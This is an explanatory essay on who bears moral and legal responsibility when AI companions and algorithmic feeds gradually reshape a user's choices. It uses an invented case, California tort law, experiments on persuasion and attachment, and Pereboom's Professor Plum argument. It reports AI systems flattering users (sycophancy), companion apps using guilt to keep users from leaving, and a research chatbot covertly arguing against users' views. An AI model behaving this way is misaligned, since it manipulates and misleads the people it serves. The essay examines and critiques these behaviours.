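# Who is responsible when an AI system gradually changes a person's choices

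## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that some companion apps have tens of millions of users. A feed is a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm selects and orders for each user. Both adapt to the people who use them, and many people use them daily for years. Over that time a person's dispositions, her lasting tendencies to want, believe, feel or act in certain ways, can change. If she then acts on the changed dispositions and someone is harmed as a result, philosophers and courts have to work out how far she, the company that built the system, or anyone else is responsible.

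In an invented case, Ruth, a 34-year-old bookkeeper for a building firm, installs a companion app after a divorce. She clicks past a notice that she is talking to software, chooses a warm personality for it and talks to it every evening for two years. The app stores what she tells it. She sees her friends less, then hardly at all, and when one of them warns her about the app, Ruth ends the friendship. She comes to believe that owning things has made her miserable, and that a former colleague, Martin, set out to wreck her marriage. The companion proposes neither idea, but its replies are sympathetic and usually agree with her. Managers at the company have internal figures on how heavy users lose touch with other people, and they have not changed the design.

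Then Ruth gives her savings to a commune she has read about. Some weeks later she harms herself badly. After her recovery she attacks Martin.

The same two years led up to all three choices, but each raises a different question about who is responsible. The gift costs Ruth money and enriches a third party, so the practical question is whether she can get the money back, and from whom. Suing the company for it would be hard. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, offers fewer remedies for purely financial loss when a user agreement governs the relationship, and that gamblers rarely win lawsuits against casinos. When Ruth harms herself, she is both the person who acts and the person who suffers, and the company's lawyers will say that she did it. Martin, whom she attacks, never opened the app or accepted its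 terms. A criminal court will try Ruth for the attack, and a civil court may have to decide whether Martin can also claim from the company.

### How the systems adapt to a user

Engineers tune a system toward something they can measure. For a feed this is often engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. The algorithm estimates how likely a user is to respond to each item, puts the most promising ones at the top, and uses her reactions to improve the next estimate. Companions can have similar targets. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) recounts that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular social chatbot, combined emotional understanding with a model of each user and optimised the design for sustained engagement. Such a target doesn't measure the effect on Ruth's friendships. If replies that draw her away from her friends also keep her talking, the optimisation will favour those replies,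 though nobody at the company chose that result. Knox and colleagues offer this kind of pathway as a hypothesis to test. They also cite an analysis of popular companion apps in which the apps commonly responded to users' goodbyes with appeals to guilt.

The best-documented adaptation is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the new version validated users' doubts and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in its trial liked it.

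Memory can add to the effect. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversation from 38 users and found that agreement tended to rise, most of all when the model received a stored profile of the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 3,298 test messages to 14 models and counted agreement only where the context called for correction or resistance. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points.

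The same researchers examined three sets of human ratings to see whether models learn flattery from people who prefer it. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was right. These figures suggest that the developer's decision to feed a profile into the model matters more than users' taste. That weakens a defence a company might offer, that its users wanted the flattery. However, the study comes from Meta, which runs its own feeds and chatbots, and it measured what models write, not how that writing affects readers.

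### Why gradual change is different

A single act of persuasion leaves the listener's standards roughly unchanged. If a stranger urges Ruth tonight to give up her savings, she can consider the idea with her usual caution, sleep on it and ring a friend. After some 700 conversations with an AI system over two years, she may have lost both the caution and the friend. Each conversation begins after the earlier ones have already changed her a little, so perhaps no evening includes a step that she would have thought large. A lawyer who later searches the logs for the sentence that changed her mind may not find one.

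It is also not obvious that anyone manipulated Ruth. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it, and accounts differ on whether it must be hidden or intended. The company intended Ruth to keep talking, but it had no view about Martin.

People also change without software, and a divorce alone might have turned Ruth against her possessions. The *induced change* is the part of the change in her dispositions that would not have occurred without the system. Suppose a psychologist could score her readiness to give everything away from 0 to 100. Over the two years her score rises from 10 to 60, but without the companion it would have risen to 25. The whole change is 50 points, and the induced change is 35. Knox and colleagues compare the actual world with another alternative, in which the user has a more responsibly designed companion. If Ruth would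 have reached 40 with that companion, only 20 points come from the design choices that a critic could hold against the company.

Nobody can run Ruth's two years again, so any such figure for an individual is a guess. For groups, most experiments have lasted weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less time with other people and lower well-being, but the link may not be causal. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on companions as early and mixed.

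### What "responsible" can mean, and who might be

The companion is *causally* responsible for the attack if it helped bring the attack about. The divorce may have helped bring it about too. Causal responsibility alone doesn't make someone blameworthy. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch without knowing that it is secretly wired to a bomb.

*Moral* responsibility concerns blame and praise. On most accounts, it requires some control over one's actions and some understanding of what may result from them. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth has the right kind of control if she acts on convictions formed in this way.

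*Legal* responsibility means the consequences that courts and statutes attach to conduct, such as paying damages, returning a gift or going to prison. It often differs from blame. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defect it took every care to avoid. The friend who stopped calling Ruth may deserve some reproach but legally owe her nothing.

*Forward-looking* responsibility concerns what someone has to do from now on, above all to prevent the next case. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on AI companions, recommends that designers not use memory to create dependency and that they let users leave without guilt. A company can accept these duties while denying that it wronged Ruth.

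Ruth and the company are the obvious candidates for responsibility. The company may have licensed its language model from a separate supplier, which would then be a candidate too, as would individual people at either firm. In the ChatGPT episode, a tester who voiced unease is in a different moral position from whoever decided to launch, though both worked for OpenAI. Often no single employee knows enough to be easily blamed, because one sets the engagement goal, another builds the memory feature and a third reads the complaints. If Ruth were 15, her parents would also be candidates, because they have a duty to supervise her. Legislators could have set rules for AI companions, so the state has at least a share of the forward-looking responsibility.

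The AI system is a cause of what happened. Philosophers have not settled whether any such system could also be a moral agent, but Martin cannot sue the companion, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

### The legal terms

This section uses American legal terms and takes its details from California law because several of the leading cases arose there. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, publishes standard jury instructions, called CACI, that explain most of the law in plain language.

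A *duty* of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. *Negligence* is a failure to take that care. The duty can cover harm that someone else directly causes. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) cite a ruling that one must not expose a person to unreasonable risk from the foreseeable conduct of a third party. Martin would rely on this ruling, with Ruth as the third party.

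*Product liability* holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products or missing warnings. Where liability is strict, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm, but not carelessness. Knox and colleagues list three claims a user might bring against an AI companion company: careless design, a defective product, and failure to warn. They add that it is unclear which branch of tort law governs AI systems, and that courts mostly rejected similar claims against the makers of video games and fast food. But in K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, a jury has since divided liability for feeds between the two companies.

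The injured person must also prove causation. In California the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), such a factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct, meaning the culpable act or omission, normally fails the test if the same harm would have occurred without it. Ruth therefore has to compare her life with the companion to the life she would have had with a properly designed one. That comparison gave 20 points above, while the comparison with no companion gave 35.

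Ruth must also show that the app more likely than not caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is statistical. Suppose heavy use raises the yearly rate of serious self-harm from 2 to 3 in every 1,000 users. The app then causes one in three cases among heavy users, so the statistics alone leave her well short of 50 percent. She would need evidence about herself, such as the logs.

A *superseding cause* is a later event or act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of legal responsibility. If the later act is a crime, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that it neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to commit that type of act. What managers knew about users like Ruth could therefore decide Martin's claim. His choice of claim also matters, because a California appeal court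 held in 2013 that this foreseeability test did not apply to a design-defect claim brought after someone threw concrete at a truck with an allegedly defective windshield.

*Section 230*, a US statute of 1996, can end a case before a jury considers any of these questions. It shields online services from liability as publishers of content that others supply. If a user posts a libel, the victim can generally sue the user but not the platform. Lawyers who sue over feeds therefore challenge the design of the feed rather than the posts. The statute applies less easily to AI companions, because the company's own system writes the replies.

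### Damages add up to 100 percent, blame need not

*Comparative fault* means dividing damages according to each party's percentage share of fault, including the injured person's. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove that the injured person was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The judge then reduces the damages by the percentage of fault that the jury assigns to the injured person. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024) applies the same reduction to strict product liability.

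Suppose Ruth's self-inflicted injuries come to $100,000, and the jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to her, 50 percent to the companion company and 20 percent to the model supplier. She recovers $70,000 and bears the other $30,000. Now suppose the managers' internal figures had come out at trial and made the jury think much worse of the company. The table compares the legal shares with a score for moral blame, which is also invented.

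| | Fault and money, figures unknown | Fault and money, figures known | Blame out of 10, figures unknown | Blame out of 10, figures known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% (30,000) | 20% (20,000) | 4 | 4 |
| Companion company | 50% (50,000) | 70% (70,000) | 6 | 9 |
| Model supplier | 20% (20,000) | 10% (10,000) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100% (100,000) | 100% (100,000) | 13 | 16 |

Ruth's legal share falls by 10,000 dollars, although her own conduct has not changed, because the shares must add up to the total loss. Even in law, the percentages do not always determine who pays. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) include the older rule that each wrongdoer is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, so a solvent company may have to pay a bankrupt supplier's part. California voters narrowed the rule in 1986 so that each defendant owes only its own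 percentage of damages for pain and suffering.

Blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. The right-hand columns illustrate this with scores out of ten, though nobody can really score blame that way and the point does not depend on the numbers. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is as responsible for the death as a lone killer would be. Some philosophers call the assumption that blame is a fixed quantity the pie fallacy. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener makes the related argument that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, rather than the "responsibility gaps" many scholars fear, which are harms for which nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control or knowledge.

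Other people's conduct can still affect how responsible someone is. Suppose two people shoot a man, and he dies only because both bullets hit him. Each shooter did only part of the killing, and one can argue that each is less responsible than a lone killer. But each shooter's responsibility would be just as low if the other gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by itself, so the reduction doesn't depend on the other shooter's guilt.

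Ruth's case works in the same way. The companion may have weakened her ability to respond to reasons, such as her friend's warning or an empty bank account, and if it did, she is less responsible for what she did. A brain tumour with the same effect would excuse her to the same degree, even though no company would be to blame. How far two years of conversation can weaken anyone in this way is an empirical question.

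## Experiments on how far feeds and chatbots change people over weeks

The experiments on this question last from 15 minutes to six months, much less than Ruth's two years. Unlike her own history, they have a comparison group of similar people who were randomly assigned a different version of the system.

### Measuring change against a baseline

Measuring the induced change in Ruth means comparing her with the person she would have been under some alternative, called the baseline. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this into a formula for what they call preference divergence:

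Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here θₜ stands for a person's preferences at time t, π for the way the AI system behaves, and π₀ for the baseline. E is the expected value, in practice an average over users, and d is a measure of distance, which can be simple subtraction if a single score describes the preference. The result is the distance between people's average preferences with the system and what those averages would be under the baseline.

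Kanwal and Tran propose the formula as a limit on AI systems. A system stays within the limit if the gaps over the whole period add up to no more than a fixed budget and the gap at each step stays under a cap. The table applies this to Ruth's readiness to give everything away, scored every six months on the invented scale from 0 to 100.

| Month | With her companion | With no companion | Gap | With a better-designed companion | Gap |
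|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| 12 | 32 | 18 | 14 | 25 | 7 |
| 18 | 46 | 22 | 24 | 33 | 13 |
| 24 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 20 |
| Sum of gaps | | | 79 | | 43 |

With a budget of 50, the companion fails if the baseline is life without a companion and passes if the baseline is a better-designed one, even though Ruth and the app are the same in both calculations.

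Kanwal and Tran describe their cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their inequality limits the size of the gap at each moment. A speed limit of 12 points per half-year would allow Ruth's companion, because the gap between Ruth with the companion and Ruth without it grows by only 6, 8, 10 and 11 points in successive half-years. The inequality is therefore more useful than a speed limit for dealing with gradual influence.

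The right baseline depends on the complaint. In a lawsuit over the app's design, the baseline should be a better-designed companion. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right standard for educational software. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction or violence. If a companion talked a heavy gambler out of betting, the formula would record a large divergence and count it against the budget. The formula measures only the size of a change, so somebody still has to judge which changes are improvements.

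In an experiment, the baseline is whatever the comparison group gets. That is often another chatbot or feed, and seldom no chatbot or feed at all.

### Opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The researchers instructed the second group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly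 argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. Researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point shift is -1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero.

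The main obstacle was that conversations offered few openings. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of them, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app partway through. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD even for people who received at least one of the arguments, and participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing mention is also much weaker than a debate, and in a typical covert conversation the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

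Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. This is the most direct evidence here on whether small influences accumulate, and it counts against the idea that they always do. But people in the covert group had, on average, only two or three such conversations in eight weeks. The effect may also wear off quickly. It was 0.099 SD among people who had had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had had one within a week. The researchers formed these groups after the fact, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the effect does fade this quickly, a remark every few weeks will never add up to much, but a remark every evening might, because each would arrive before the last had worn off.

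Unlike Ruth's companion, the experimental chatbot also had to find an excuse to mention basic income and then argue against what the person thought. Ruth brought up Martin and her possessions herself, night after night, and her companion agreed with her. Velez and colleagues regard the scarcity of openings to raise a topic as the main protection against covert persuasion, but it would not have protected Ruth.

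Because a feed chooses what a user sees, it doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Those switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility toward the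 other side did not change.

By contrast, people kept their opinions when the researchers moved them from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues infer that early exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects, probably because it led people to follow conservative activists, whose accounts stay in a user's feed after the algorithm is switched off. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

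That inference is weak because the researchers compared two sets of users, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people and measuring their opinions afterwards. People who had actively chosen a chronological feed may react differently from those who had accepted the default. It is also unclear how much of the lasting change is in the user's mind, since part of it is in the list of accounts she follows. She picked those accounts with the algorithm's help and could quickly unfollow them, which may make her more responsible for what they show her than for the original feed.

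The result may explain why two earlier findings seemed to conflict. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election and found no effect on political attitudes. But when researchers cut people off from Facebook in 2018, polarisation fell. The first study compared one feed with another, while the second compared using Facebook with not using it, so a defendant could truthfully cite the first and a plaintiff the second.

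Researchers have also compared feeds with alternatives that a company could have offered. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed affective polarisation, or dislike of people on the other political side. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension gave 9,386 desktop users either their normal feeds on three platforms or feeds reordered by one of five alternative algorithms. The alternatives reduced polarisation. A lawyer attacking a feed's design would want this comparison because it shows what a different design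 would have done. However, the test covered only desktop use, and disliking political opponents is very different from harming someone.

### Attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial on companions, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of an open language model to turn its warmth up or down in five steps, from cold and formal to a chatbot that joked, claimed to have feelings and treated the user as a friend. They had 2,026 British adults each talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and others discussed UK policy.

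At first, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4. Attachment increased over the same period. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, somewhat faster with the warm versions. Overall, people with a warm version rated this sadness 6 points higher than people with a cold one. Their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

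Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. In addiction, a person can crave something she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of this separation in their results. After the month, people who had used a warm version were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, and people who had discussed emotional topics were 7 points more inclined than those who had discussed policy.

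Moderately warm versions created more attachment than the warmest ones. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical model of 2025 was already warmer than neutral, so a general-purpose chatbot from that year is not a neutral baseline for a companion chatbot.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the weekly rise. Much of it came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness at the end of a month's routine is not a disorder. The rise also can't continue at the same rate. At 2 points a week, Ruth would pass the top of the scale within the first year, so the rise must flatten somewhere, but we can't tell where from a four-week trial.

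A smaller study with a different baseline found an effect in the same direction. In the five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, researchers encouraged 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. They found an increase in attachment to AI. Because the study was small and exploratory, it adds only a little support and doesn't provide a useful estimate of the effect's size.

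### Time spent

A company that optimises for engagement cares most directly about how much time people spend on its product, and the effects on time are large and quick. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies tried to hold the user back, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the user was abandoning the companion. (The paper's abstract gives 43 percent.) The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a company can build a companion that doesn't try to stop users from leaving.

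In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to an experimental AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a polite reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds, and the average number of further messages rose from 0.23 to 3.6. When it clung to them by claiming to exist only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

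Statistical tests suggested that people stayed in the conversation out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, they found that three-quarters of these people had repeated that they wanted to go, and that many were just being polite to the machine.

This experiment shows only a short-term effect, because participants had known the companion for 15 minutes and the experiment ended at most ten minutes after their goodbye. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them to prolong a conversation might later lose the user. The results don't show whether a user's tastes or beliefs change, but they do matter for Ruth's consent. If an app keeps people talking after they have said they want to leave, the company can't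 treat the length of her evenings on it as proof that she wanted them to be that long.

A feed has a smaller effect on how much people use a platform. On X, people the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed were 5 percentage points less likely to cut down their use than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

### Wellbeing

Talking to an AI companion can make people feel better for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment that compared daily chatbot users with a control group. On four of the seven days, the users were less lonely immediately after their session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because participants experienced the daily check-ins as attention.

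The improvement does not seem to build up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lifted people's mood during a session, but the lift shrank over the month. At the end, the researchers found no difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions. The estimated difference was -0.02 SD, with a margin of error that excludes anything beyond about 0.1 SD in either direction. People who had discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off (by 0.09 SD) than those who had discussed policy, but no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. The policy group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that a month of emotional conversation takes up time that could have done people some good, rather than harming them.

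OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants typed to a chatbot or spoke to one with a neutral or an engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended, for nine combinations in all. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four outcomes measured by questionnaire: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

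The first version reported differences between the combinations. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the conditions. Citing this trial as proof that voice chatbots help or harm people therefore relies on a result that the revision no longer reports. The trial also cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier, because every participant had one.

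Finding no effect means less in a small trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) studied 183 people. If split evenly into two groups, a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or larger, more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. A trial this small would miss most of the effects in this section.

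For feeds, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing in either direction. In a trial that Kanwal and Tran cite, removing Facebook entirely before the 2018 US election raised people's reported wellbeing. Again, the result depends on whether a feed is compared with a different feed or with no platform at all.

### Whether the change outlasts the use

Dispositions are lasting by definition, but in most of these experiments the final measurement came while people were still using the system or just after they stopped.

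| Study | Comparison group | Last measurement | What it captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, covert arguments | Ordinary chatbot | End of the eight weeks | Current opinion |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | Chat on a neutral topic | Immediately afterwards | Current opinion |
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Balanced chatbot | Three weeks later | Opinion that partly lasted |
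| Gauthier and colleagues | Other feed setting | End of about seven weeks | Current opinion and followed accounts |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder chatbot | End of the month | Attachment, future intentions and wellbeing |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Polite farewell | Within about ten minutes | Behaviour during use |
| Fang and colleagues | Other chatbot versions | End of the four weeks | Loneliness and dependence |

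The clearest test of persistence is the side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran in the weeks before the main trial. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise made opinions more favourable by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later 0.101 SD remained, about 60 percent of the original effect. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that a single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later.

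How long the companion's influence had to last depends on which of Ruth's acts is in question. She gave away her savings while she was still talking to the companion every evening, so an influence that faded without regular use would have been enough. The attack on Martin came later, after her recovery. If she had stopped using the app by then, anyone who blamed the company for the attack would have to argue that the app's effect on her lasted after she stopped.

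### What averages hide

The formula for preference divergence compares one average with another, and so do nearly all of the results above. Suppose an app has no effect on 990 of its 1,000 users but moves the other ten 50 points toward giving everything away. The average rises by half a point. If scores on the scale have a standard deviation of 20, that is 0.025 SD, less than the covert persuasion effect. An expert could honestly testify that the app has almost no effect on the average user, but the court would learn very little about the ten who changed. If half of the users moved up by 20 points and half moved down by 20, the changes would cancel out and the formula would give zero.

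Some of the trials give limited evidence of how much people varied. In the trial on X, opinions shifted mostly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, a small number of people used the chatbot far more than everyone else. They chose to do so, so if heavy users turn out lonelier, loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Kirk and colleagues sorted their participants by whether liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23.4 percent, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. But ratings vary from week to week, so this kind of sorting will put some people in every category by chance. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 20 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 12 who had emotional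 conversations with a warm chatbot instead of policy conversations with a cold one. A company with ten million users could not dismiss a rate like that, though the pattern is a trend in two ratings over a month, not a diagnosis.

Serious harm is rarer still, and trials of this size can't detect it. In the earlier example, heavy use raises the yearly rate of serious self-harm from 2 to 3 in every 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 39,000 heavy users and as many people in a comparison group for a year. No ethics committee would let them assign people to heavy use to measure how often it leads to serious self-harm.

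The International AI Safety Report calls the evidence on companions early and mixed, which is especially true of the evidence on their long-term effects. On the evidence above, people may tire of a companion as its appeal fades, or they may grow more attached to it even after they stop enjoying it. Long-term effects on political opinions are also uncertain. The University of St.Gallen, where a researcher on the X study works, suggests that party identity may shift too, but much too slowly for an experiment of several weeks to show. Researchers can follow users for years without assigning them companions, but those users chose to have one. In the British trial, people with poorer social lives ended the month with a stronger wish for AI companionship, so if a long study found lonely people among heavy users, it would be hard to tell whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Jurors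 in cases such as K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube have to decide causation from expert testimony based on this kind of evidence.

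## Professor Plum: the four-case argument about manipulated choice

Even if a court knew that the companion had caused 35 points of the 50-point rise in Ruth's readiness to give everything away, it would still have to decide whether she is less to blame for acting on wishes that a company's product had shaped. Philosophers approach this problem through invented cases in which someone shapes a person's reasoning completely and nobody disputes the facts. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom devised the most discussed set, about a Professor Plum who murders a Ms White.

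Pereboom wants to refute *compatibilism*, the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. The dispute is about a kind of responsibility called *basic desert*. Someone who deserves blame in this sense deserves it simply because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good (Caruso 2014, summarizing Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*).

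### The four cases

In each case Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and the same reasoning goes on in his brain. Only the causes behind it differ.

In the first case, *direct control*, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he begins to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have done so if they had not pressed it.

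In the second case, *programming*, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly often, though not always. They intend him to decide to kill decades later, in just these circumstances.

In the third case, *training*, it is Plum's community rather than neuroscientists that makes him as selfish as he is in the other cases. His training ends before he is old enough to prevent or alter it.

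In the fourth case, the *ordinary* one, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. His selfish streak and his decision, like everything else, follow from the past and the laws of nature.

Pereboom builds the cases so that Plum meets the best-known conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. In all four:

- Plum acts in character, because selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him, and no irresistible desire drives him. Both conditions go back to David Hume.
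- He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, as Harry Frankfurt requires.
- He responds to reasons. If he had expected worse consequences for himself, he would not have killed White. This is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's condition.
- He can understand moral reasons and act on them, and he typically does so when the selfish reasons are weak. This is Jay Wallace's condition.

The argument then runs as follows:

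1. In the direct-control case Plum meets all these conditions, yet he does not deserve blame.
2. No difference that matters to blame separates direct control from programming, programming from training, or training from the ordinary case.
3. So Plum does not deserve blame in the ordinary case.
4. If determinism is true, everyone who does wrong is in the position of Plum in the ordinary case.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame, and compatibilism is false.

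The second premise needs the most support, and Pereboom defends it one step at a time. He thinks it would be unprincipled to excuse Plum when the neuroscientists act a few seconds before his decision but blame him when they act forty years before it. The step from training to the ordinary case looks harder to justify, because nobody manipulates Plum in the ordinary case. Pereboom responds by imagining a machine that arose by chance, without a designer, and does to Plum's brain exactly what the neuroscientists do. Plum would seem no more blameworthy than before, so the presence of a manipulator cannot be what excuses him. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of Plum's innocence is that causes beyond his control settled his decision, which is equally true in the ordinary case.

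In the 2001 version of the first case, which Matheson (2015) quotes at length in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, the neuroscientists created Plum and often take over his reasoning, producing each of his mental states from moment to moment. Pereboom replaced this with the single button in 2014, after Demetriou (2010) had objected in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* that a man under such control is not acting at all. The newest wording, which De Marco and Cyr (2024) reproduce in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, only modernises the equipment. Matheson considers the 2014 change a mistake. The Plum of 2014 is often selfish anyway, and a motivational poster urging him to "just do it" might have given him the same push, which few people would accept as an excuse for murder.

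### Which case is closest to Ruth's

Of the four cases, training is the closest to Ruth's, because the influence on her took two years, worked through ordinary experience and changed how she was inclined to reason afterwards. A feed or a companion can look more like the button, since it puts something in front of a person just before she decides. The table shows how Ruth's case differs from training.

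| Case | What shapes the person's reasoning | When | Could the person have stopped it? | What the shapers intend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Neuroscientists with a button | Just before the decision | No | The murder |
| Programming | Neuroscientists | At the beginning of life | No | The murder |
| Training | The community | In childhood | No, Plum was too young | Selfishness |
| Ordinary | Upbringing, circumstances and the laws of nature | Throughout life | No | No one plans it |
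| Ruth | A companion, a divorce and much else | From age 34 to 36 | Yes, at least at first | More conversation |

Ruth was an adult with settled habits and friends when she installed the app. She clicked past the notice, picked the warm personality and ended a friendship over a warning. A critic can hold her responsible for those choices and for some of what followed, whereas Plum never had such choices. A child who starts scrolling at ten is much more like Plum in the training case.

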